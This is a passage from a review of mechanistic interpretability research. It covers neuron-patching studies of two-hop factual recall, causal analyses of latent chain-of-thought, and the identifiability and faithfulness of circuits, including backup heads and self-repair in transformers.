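The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. The outcome was the *margin*, the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six ranked next by a gradient estimate, which allowed neurons with weak individual effects to be included.

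Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly the group's effect, and the pattern was nearly the same on reworded questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24%. Most researchers would probably take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

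But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, even if the right option in the other question had a different letter. The activations vary little between questions. A typical one has a magnitude of about 2.5 and differs by only about 0.12 from its average over the other questions. The same neuron was the most important for all ten questions. The group seems to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about Paris or any other capital.

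Changing the question therefore has almost no effect on the answer through these neurons, so they can't be an important step between the question's content and the answer, at least on the questions tested. Copying values from other questions reveals this, but comparing the neurons with random ones doesn't, because random neurons mostly don't supply anything the model needs.

This is a reason for caution about the Lion King experiment, whose reported control was a set of random neurons. The model's wrong answer was specifically the bridge entity, "Simba", but a somewhat impaired model could give that answer too, since the small models in Yavuz's second study typically make the same mistake without any intervention. Asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, for example, they may say "Denmark".

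### Disjoint groups that change the answer

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris, and tested three models on them. The models answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their main phrasing. He kept the chains for which a model answered both single-step questions and the combined question correctly by a sufficient margin.

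For each chain, he ran the model on the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into a run on the combined question, which asks who killed that character's father. He copied them only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In the table, an answer "flips" if the copying makes the model score the bridge entity above the right answer. Effects are median reductions in the margin as a share of its original value, so an effect of 1 reduces the margin to zero.

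| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer starts with the bridge entity | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons needed to flip the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Neurons needed across all flipped chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
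| Effect on the group's own chain | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Effect of copying from another chain's combined question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Unlike the group in the first study, these neurons matter much more for their own chain than for others. Copying their values raises the logit of the bridge entity by a median of 4.1 and lowers that of the right answer by 3.7. But in the last row, copying values from an unrelated chain also removes most of the margin, so a good part of the effect is disruption that doesn't depend on information about Simba. The count of written answers is also slightly generous, since one of Qwen's nine was "Liverpool, England", which includes the right answer but was a reply to a question about a country.

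The full group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, the effect grew gradually as Yavuz copied more neurons, and four were enough in Qwen. In many chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Additive effects can produce disjoint subsets that each flip the answer, even if the model doesn't have two separate mechanisms, as in an OR gate. The effects here were roughly additive, since the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the subsets' effects. Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three of them flip the answer, so there are many disjoint pairs of subsets. If the margin is 3.5, it takes four, and any two sets of four out of six must overlap.

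The results fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data, so he presents this as exploratory. He also identified the disjoint subsets by the margin alone, without checking the model's written answers. The four small Lion King subsets whose written answers he did check in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

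The study provides good evidence about how much of a group is needed to change an answer, but it doesn't test the chain from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. If the copied neurons represented Simba as an intermediate step, copying them into the combined question should leave the answer at "Scar", since Simba was already the bridge entity. The answer changes to "Simba" because the copied activations come from a run in which the model was about to output "Simba". They are probably closer to "say Simba" features than to a representation that later layers use to find a killer.

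A better test would use a source with a different bridge entity but the same second step, as in the swap from Texas to California. For example, one could copy the representation of the main character from a question about *Hamlet* into the question about *The Lion King*. If the model then answered "Claudius", who killed Hamlet's father, it would be using the copied character to find the answer. The copying would probably also have to happen at an earlier position or layer, because the model may already have done much of the computation by the last token.

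### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model can answer a two-step question in a single pass through its layers. For longer problems, most models write out their reasoning, but some experimental models take their own hidden vectors as input instead of words. One method, Coconut, uses the model's final hidden vector at one position as the input at the next, without turning it into a token. Another, CODI, trains a model to do something similar while matching the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

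Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treat the vectors as variables in an SCM. With six vectors H₁ to H₆, question x and answer Y, and leaving out randomness, the equations are

Hₜ = fₜ(H₁, …, Hₜ₋₁, x)

Y = g(H₁, …, H₆, x)

The researchers set one vector to zero, had the model recompute the later ones, and checked whether the answer changed. They tested both methods this way on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen with up to 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, several of the models changed their answers in 10% to 20% of cases or more. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. The steps that mattered more were often in the middle, and stronger models changed their answers less.

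Li and colleagues drew an arrow from step t to a later step s by setting the vector at t to zero and decoding an answer directly from s. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence that this causes in the model's predictions of the correct answer. Their simplified graphs show only the strongest arrow out of each step. They applied the same analysis to models that write out their reasoning, dividing the text into up to six steps. The written steps formed something close to a chain, with most of the strongest arrows leading to the next step. In the hidden-vector models, many of the strongest arrows skipped steps, and in Coconut they often went from an early step straight to the last one.

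The researchers conclude that influence often bypasses the intermediate steps, but their measure can't establish this because it captures total effects. When they change H₁, the model recomputes all the later vectors, so an arrow from H₁ to H₆ includes any influence that passes through H₂, H₃, H₄ and H₅.

Suppose a model is a chain, H₁ → H₂ → H₃, but one can decode the answer well only from H₃. Setting H₁ to zero will then have a small effect on the answer decoded from H₂ and a large effect on the one decoded from H₃. The graph will show an edge from H₁ to H₃ that skips H₂, although H₁ affects H₃ only through H₂. One can test whether a route skips the intermediate steps by changing H₁ while holding those steps at their original values.

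The comparison with written reasoning is also difficult because the two kinds of model use the last layer's vector differently. In an ordinary transformer, this vector at one token can influence later positions only through the token the model outputs, whereas Coconut uses the vector itself as the next input. Setting it to zero may therefore be a much more drastic change in Coconut, which could account for some of the difference between the graphs.

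Whether a hidden step appears to "contain" an answer also depends on the decoding method. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs gave both answers, one way of decoding the hidden vectors suggested that the model favoured one answer from early on, while another suggested that both answers remained possible until the last step.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, extended such experiments to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a simple linear map could turn hidden vectors into close approximations of the model's states during written reasoning. They then intervened on the vectors:

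| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all hidden vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all except the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move it in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all hidden vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

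In the first row, nearly 90% of answers stay the same without any hidden vectors, which suggests that in most cases the final answer doesn't depend on a chain that runs through them. Keeping the first vector prevents only about a fifth of the changes, which isn't strong evidence that it is especially critical. The paper, however, interprets the vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning steps and the early ones as critical.

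The targeted edits have large effects because the researchers designed them to favour particular answers. Like other kinds of steering, they are weak evidence about what the vectors normally do.

Chang and colleagues also argue that replacing the whole sequence transfers a "reasoning plan" from one problem to another. Their evidence is a score for whether the change moves toward the other problem's answer, which was 48.3% for hidden vectors and 30.0% for written reasoning. But swapping the hidden vectors changed only one answer in forty. If the vectors contained a plan that the model followed, swapping in the plan for a different problem should change many more answers, as it does with written reasoning.

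### Chains of written sentences

A sentence in written reasoning is already a variable that people can read. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured a sentence's importance by resampling. The researchers stopped a model's reasoning just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and compared the final answers with those it reached when the original sentence was kept. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and returned to an earlier step, tended to have a large influence.

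To draw arrows between sentences, the researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions of the words in each later sentence. The resulting graph can cover an entire solution, so it is far longer than the Dallas chain.

An arrow between sentences, unlike one between activations, summarises many passes through the whole network, one for each token, without describing the computation inside them. The model also generates words partly at random, so replacing a sentence changes the probabilities of many possible continuations, and estimating the effect requires repeated samples.

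Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "The capital is Austin". If we delete the first sentence and the model still writes "Austin", it didn't need the sentence, but it may still have needed an internal representation of Texas, which it could have worked out again while reading the question. If we change the sentence to "Dallas is in California" and the model answers "Sacramento", we learn that it uses what it has written, but we still don't know which attention heads and neurons mapped the state to its capital.

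Blocking attention to a sentence may also remove information that the sentence doesn't mention, because the activations at its tokens hold information about all the earlier text. An arrow from the sentence could therefore be real even if the sentence's meaning had nothing to do with the effect.

Graphs of this kind also leave out any reasoning that a model does without writing it down, and recent models do more of it.

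### The experiments compared

| Study | Chain length | Variables | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, capitals | 2 steps, plus a shortcut | Groups of transcoder features | Suppress groups, swap Texas for California | "Austin" becomes "Sacramento" |
| Lindsey and colleagues, poetry | About 3 steps | Groups of transcoder features | Suppress or add planned words | The last word's probabilities change |
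| Arora and colleagues | 2 steps | 23 neurons in six groups | Multiply activations | Five of the six groups change the top answer |
| Cammarata | 2 steps | 18 neurons | Remove the group | "Scar" becomes "Simba" |
| Yavuz | 2 steps, but no test of the arrows | 12 neurons per chain | Copy every subset from the first-step question | 28 of 32 answers flip, often with only a few neurons |
| Li and colleagues | 6 steps | Hidden vectors | Set one vector to zero | Many strong arrows skip steps, but they measure total effects |
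| Chang and colleagues | A sequence of hidden vectors | Hidden vectors | Remove, edit or replace vectors | Removing all of them changes 10.7% of answers |
| *Thought Anchors* | A whole written solution | Sentences | Resample a sentence or block attention to it | Plans and returns to earlier steps matter most |

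## Identifiability: whether the evidence fixes one chain

The attribution graph for Claude and the neuron groups in Llama both suggest that a model can get from Dallas to Austin through Texas. But each study reported the graph that its own method produced, and a different graph might have fitted the same experiments equally well. Joshi and colleagues state this problem precisely using three terms from causal inference. An *estimand* is the quantity we want to estimate, such as the change in the logit of "Austin" when State changes from Texas to California. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. The estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis in a class gives it the same value.

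We can sometimes answer a question about the chain without identifying the whole explanation. Suppose two graphs fit all our experiments, and information about Texas passes through a different attention head in each. We know that Texas matters, because it matters in both graphs, but we don't know which head carries the information.

### What computation settles

Researchers can calculate a single exact value for the effect of a path in a neural network by combining activations from two runs. In medicine, the effect of a path may not be identifiable from the data even when everyone accepts the causal diagram, as with AZT and pneumonia.

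A network's equations determine every activation, but they don't determine which combination of activations we should call State. Rotating two factors can even turn one path into two. The equations don't determine the causal graph either, because researchers want a short one that leaves out most of the network, and many short graphs may reproduce the same behaviour.

### Recovering variables from activations alone

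If activations are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, the data determine the factors' axes. This guarantee disappears if the mixture can be nonlinear, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to separate the factors behind a dataset without labels. To see the idea of the proof, take two independent variables that are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

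1. Turn each variable into a Gaussian one by matching percentiles, so that 0.9 becomes the 90th percentile of a Gaussian.
2. Rotate the two Gaussian variables by 45 degrees. They are still independent Gaussians.
3. Turn them back into variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each now depends on both of the originals. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes roughly (0.82, 0.82). Any function that produces activations from the old variables can be rewritten to produce them from the new ones by first undoing the three steps. Both versions fit the data perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

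Some further assumption is therefore necessary, such as the sparsity that SAEs rely on. Liu and colleagues try to justify a linear mixture instead of simply assuming one. They imagine that hidden concepts, such as topic and tense, generate both a text and its next token. They prove that the vector f(x) from which a language model predicts the next token is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts' values, given the text) + b

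where A is a mixing matrix and b is a constant. The proof needs the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts, the model's token vectors to be sufficiently varied, and different next tokens to imply similar probabilities for the concepts. If these conditions hold, we don't have to worry about nonlinear scrambling.

However, A may have more columns than f(x) has dimensions, so Liu and colleagues still have to assume sparsity, as with SAEs. The theorem also applies only to the vector at the end of the network, and a representation of Texas that the model uses as an intermediate step would be in an earlier layer.

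### What extra information can settle

One remedy is to record something else about each text, such as its type. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in news articles, but the first has variance 4 in legal documents. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new factors are still uncorrelated in news articles, but in legal documents they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original axes give uncorrelated factors in both types of text. Theorems about nonlinear mixtures use the same idea, with stronger requirements on how much the factors vary between contexts.

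Another remedy is to intervene on the hidden variables indirectly, by changing the prompt and comparing the activations. We can't set State directly inside a network until we know where it is. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If some pairs differ only in language and others only in sentiment, the differences between their activations give the directions for language and sentiment.

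Joshi and colleagues give two identifiability results. *Linear identifiability* means recovering the concepts up to a linear transformation, which can leave them mixed together, and they argue that this isn't enough for steering. *Permutation identifiability* means that each recovered variable matches one concept, though their order and scale remain unknown. This stronger result depends on how the pairs vary. They point out that if sentiment and topic always change together, the method won't separate them.

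The Dallas question has this problem. Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" changes the city but not the state or its capital, so such pairs help separate City from State. But replacing it with "Oakland" changes all three, and no ordinary pair of cities changes the state but not the capital. We could use prompts that begin "Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston", but the model may handle them differently from ordinary questions.

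### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

SAEs trained on the same model don't all learn the same features. Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one, and others were combinations of the smaller one's features.

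This could just mean that a larger SAE gives a more detailed description. But that explanation doesn't apply to the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained, which differed only in their random starting weights. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were the same. There may be far more real features than either SAE can hold, so that each finds a different selection. Even then, two researchers who traced the Dallas prompt with different SAEs could draw different graphs and have no good reason to prefer one. Choosing the graph whose features are easier to label wouldn't help much, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

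### Eighty-five circuits in a tiny network

Using neurons as the variables avoids this instability but doesn't determine the graph. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

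They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. There are so many because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. For instance, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.5 as a 1, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5.

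The study used interchange interventions to test two different algorithms for XOR, searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms passed every intervention, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where its variables were.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, probably because each neuron was then involved in more of the computation. Language models are enormous but also perform a huge number of tasks, so it's hard to know which trend matters more for them.

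These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Some of the 85 circuits are probably copies of others with unnecessary connections added, and two interpretations that divide a neuron's values at different points may describe the same arithmetic. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they kept only the simplest.

### Two parallel paths

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an example small enough to solve completely. It is the OR gate from earlier, with two nodes, A and B, that each copy an input X of 0 or 1. Consider three possible circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, where any node outside the circuit is fixed at 0:

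| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, but set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the correct one, {A, B}, and leaves the other two tied. Setting one node at a time rules out every circuit except {A, B}. For example, {B} fails when we set A to 1 because it omits the path through A.

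Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but never enlarge it. It is hard to know which tests to add, though. Here we knew that there were two paths and where to intervene, but in a language model a second path may be active only on certain prompts. Even a large set of swaps can leave many explanations that fit perfectly, as the XOR network shows.

### Two circuits for the same sentences

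In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task about Mary and John. They used gradient descent to find a small set of arrows that could do the task with every other arrow set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those arrows. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 arrows but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the arrows that appear in either.

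Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the arrows' effects on the output are roughly additive, a circuit gives the right answer whenever its arrows' effects sum to a large enough margin for the right name. There are so many ways to choose a thousand arrows from about 32,000 that many very different choices will have almost the same total. Additive effects likewise allowed disjoint groups of neurons to flip an answer in Yavuz's experiments.

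The researchers conclude that there isn't even a small core that every circuit needs, but their evidence for this is weaker. In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 arrows appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. But if the circuits had been random sets of that size, we would expect no arrow to appear in all 20. The researchers also report that a shared set of 11 arrows did the task with over 90% accuracy by itself, which suggests that there is a core.

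From these 11 arrows they extracted a path of three, from the input to the first MLP, then to one late attention head, then to the output. It was right 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who first studied this task, had found that this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. With nothing to direct its attention, it probably attends to all the words about equally, so it lowers the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the three-arrow circuit gets most answers right by a crude method that the full model may not usually use.

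Without these three arrows, the search failed to find a good circuit for the whole task, but it found good ones when the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names. A single circuit for the whole dataset may therefore combine different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* criticises standard methods because they average each arrow's score over all the prompts and return one circuit, without checking whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

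How much the circuits differ also depends on the test they have to pass. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their arrows in the easier test and 34% in the harder one. The harder test ruled out some of the alternatives, but 34% overlap is still far from a unique circuit.

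### Do different circuits work differently?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can look different but do the same thing. They studied five Pythia models on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D, later sees A B C, and should output D. They divided the prompts into four groups by how common their tokens were, and added a fifth group with a natural mixture. They then ran ACDC three times for each model and group, which gave 75 circuits.

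In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits found for rare and common tokens came from repeating the search on a new sample. Two circuits from different frequency groups shared on average 36.6% of their combined arrows, while two from the same group shared 38.5%.

Some arrows appeared in the circuits for only one group. Adding these to the arrows common to all five groups raised accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the arrows' own group. In the four larger models, the arrows that appeared in at least three groups were enough for almost all of the circuits' accuracy. The arrows common to all the groups also involved a disproportionate number of the heads that perform induction. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that depended on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

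This is good evidence that the models don't have one copying circuit for rare tokens and another for common ones. It is harder to establish that there is only one mechanism, because a model might have two ways to copy a token that both work well on every group. The researchers also swapped activations between groups, and the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they replaced the whole residual stream at the last position, where all the routes to the answer meet, so this doesn't show which route the model used. The shared induction heads are better evidence for a single mechanism.

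The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues searched for working circuits that were as different as possible, while Makou and colleagues looked for what ordinary searches have in common. A network could easily have a mechanism that most searches find and also contain other sets of arrows that can do the task alone. An unusual circuit would then be evidence of what the network's parts can do, but not necessarily of how much they normally contribute.

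Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the differences between them. Many studies keep every outgoing arrow from each selected component, including arrows that the search rejected, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections that aren't in it. In the largest model, keeping the rejected arrows raised the accuracy of the arrows common to all five groups by 85 percentage points.

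Having several circuits is also a problem for the test that Sun and Toneva use to compare two networks' algorithms. The test assumes that changing components outside a network's circuit leaves the mechanism the same, but if there is a second circuit, some of those components may belong to it.

### Stating the assumptions

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their estimand, the interventions they used, and the hypotheses their results can't distinguish. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. In a typical example, researchers find one circuit that affects a behaviour and call it *the* circuit for that behaviour.

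Lin and Liu propose that any paper making causal claims should have a numbered list of assumptions, with a test or a sensitivity analysis for each. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, as if it established the causal claim.

They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section. But its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could easily have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. The first audit is more informative, although it had one coder and a small, hand-picked sample.

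Lin and Liu borrow their proposal from economics, where researchers often can't run the experiment they want and so need assumptions to estimate an effect. Interpretability researchers can directly measure what a patch does to a prompt, but they need assumptions to conclude that the patch reveals how the network normally works, such as the assumption that it didn't activate a path that is usually inactive. A short list of these assumptions would be useful. A dedicated section matters less and could become a formality.

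*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the problem as statistical. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes that researchers specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

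The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. In one example, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. Such comparisons are easy to run and would prevent some embarrassing mistakes. But they can't show which of several explanations is correct, because 85 circuits in a trained network could all do better than anything found in a random one.

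### Whether an explanation has to be unique

On a pragmatic view, an explanation need not be unique if it is useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues answer that an explanation's success on one task is a poor guide to its success elsewhere unless that success rules out explanations that would fail there. They also accept that different uses require different amounts of precision. Steering a model may only require identifying a group of related concepts together, while editing a single fact may require separating them.

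This seems right, so the same ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. If we only want a model to answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, it doesn't matter which of several working interventions we use. But suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and we wanted to update the model. If the model looks up capitals by state, editing the step that leads from Texas to Austin should correct its answers for Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city. If it has memorised a capital for each city, we would have to correct the answers one by one. Both explanations fit the Dallas prompt, but they predict different results for El Paso, so testing the edit there would give us a reason to choose between them.

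## Faithfulness: cancelling paths, backup paths and the tests used

An experiment can also show no effect where the chain has a real arrow. Two fields use the word *faithfulness* in connection with this problem, but with different meanings. In causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, the faithfulness assumption is that the system under study has no dependence hidden by causal paths that cancel exactly. In interpretability, the faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes the computation the network performs.

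### The faithfulness assumption

A causal graph implies that certain variables are statistically independent, sometimes only after we control for others. In the chain X → A → Y, for example, X and Y are independent once we control for A. Under the faithfulness assumption, which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines use for causal discovery, the data contain no independencies except those the graph implies. An algorithm can then remove the arrow between two variables whenever it finds them independent.

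This fails when two paths cancel, as in the earlier example with contributions of +0.8 and −0.8. The usual defence is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. Suppose X affects Y directly and also through A, and the indirect path has coefficients 0.8 and 0.5. The paths cancel only if the direct coefficient is exactly −0.4. If the direct coefficient is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, the probability that it is exactly −0.4 is zero.

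But near-cancellation is enough to cause errors in a finite sample. If the direct coefficient is −0.39, the correlation between X and Y is about 0.01, and it takes roughly 40,000 observations to distinguish that from zero. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) simulated random graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average. At least one correlation that should have been nonzero was below 0.01 in about 90% of the graphs, and below 0.001 in about 70%. This happened more often in graphs with more variables and arrows. Excluding small coefficients helped in sparse graphs, but hardly at all when many parallel paths connected the same two variables.

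A single near-zero correlation was enough for a graph to count, and ten variables give 45 pairs with 256 sets of controls for each, so the result doesn't mean that most arrows are hidden. But a transformer's residual stream creates an enormous number of parallel paths, which is the unfavourable case.

A network's layers give us the order of its variables. Uhler and colleagues point out that when we know the order, we can test each arrow directly while controlling for the other earlier variables, and the problem doesn't arise. An experimenter who measures only total effects can still run into it, because effects along different paths can cancel.

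Networks also break the faithfulness assumption because their equations are deterministic. In a chain A → B → C, the value of A determines B. Once we control for A, B no longer varies and can't be correlated with C, even though it causes C. Statistical methods therefore need B to vary for reasons other than A, and in practice that variation comes from variables the graph leaves out.

### Backup heads and self-repair

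The argument from coincidence assumes that nothing favours coefficients that cancel. A thermostat is a counterexample because it is designed to offset the effect of the weather. Cold weather cools a house but also turns on the heating, so the indoor temperature may hardly vary with the weather. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so it could produce compensation too, and several experiments suggest that it does.

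In the task about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found three *name mover* heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When they removed all three at once, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They picked out the eight with the largest effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. They suspected that these backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

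Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, which they call the *Hydra effect*. Later MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less.

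Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

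Some self-repair comes from normalisation, which usually enlarges what remains in the residual stream after a head's output is removed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this recovers about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. This repair is a side effect of the arithmetic, and they think other apparent repairs may also be side effects of putting the model in an unnatural state.

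They also observed that some "backup" heads move names in ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. This suggests that several heads can do the same job, with later ones acting only if earlier ones haven't, rather than some serving only as backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases *overdetermination*, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the result. The dissimilar circuits that Chen and colleagues found in 2026 are further evidence that networks contain such alternatives.

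### How a real link can appear to do nothing

Suppose that a Texas feature directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "Austin". Here is what happens when we remove this contribution from three invented networks:

| Network | Logit change if later components respond | Logit change if we hold them at their original outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Backup: an inactive head adds 1.8 once the Texas contribution is gone | −0.2 | −2.0 |
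| Erasure: a later MLP normally subtracts 70% of the contribution | −0.6 | −2.0 |

An experimenter who lets the later components respond could easily dismiss the link in the second network. An algorithm like ACDC would delete it if the threshold were high enough. Holding the later components fixed reveals the link in all three networks.

But the fixed measurement isn't always the better one. In the third network, the MLP subtracts 1.4 on every ordinary run in response to the Texas contribution, so the feature's net effect is only 0.6. In the second, the backup does nothing on an ordinary run, so a change of −0.2 greatly understates what the feature normally contributes. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. Pearl's definitions make this clearer, because the two columns are a total effect and a direct effect, and we can report both.

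Strictly speaking, only erasure involves paths that cancel on ordinary inputs. A backup path violates the related assumption that removing a cause doesn't create a new one. Lin and Liu call this assumption *pathway exclusivity* and list it among the unstated assumptions of patching.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about the consequences for circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate usually won't make an important component look unimportant. This mistake is more likely for borderline components and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers.

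### Scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues didn't want to judge their circuit only by whether it worked. Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when circuit C runs with all other heads replaced by averages, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the components in K. They propose three criteria:

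- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness:* |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- *Minimality:* for every component v in the circuit, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K that doesn't contain v.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. An explanation that includes only one of them is faithful. But if we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty while the model still works, so the completeness test fails. The minimality test needs the set K for a similar reason. If the explanation includes both circuits, removing a component from one makes no difference until we have also removed the other.

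The circuit for names did well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. Completeness is harder to test because there are far too many subsets of heads to try them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model gave small differences between the two, but a search for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. So the circuit still lacks something that matters when certain heads are missing.

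Lin and Liu criticise this work for not stating the assumption that the circuit contains all the causal pathways. The criticism seems a little harsh, since the completeness score tests that assumption and the researchers reported that the circuit failed that test.

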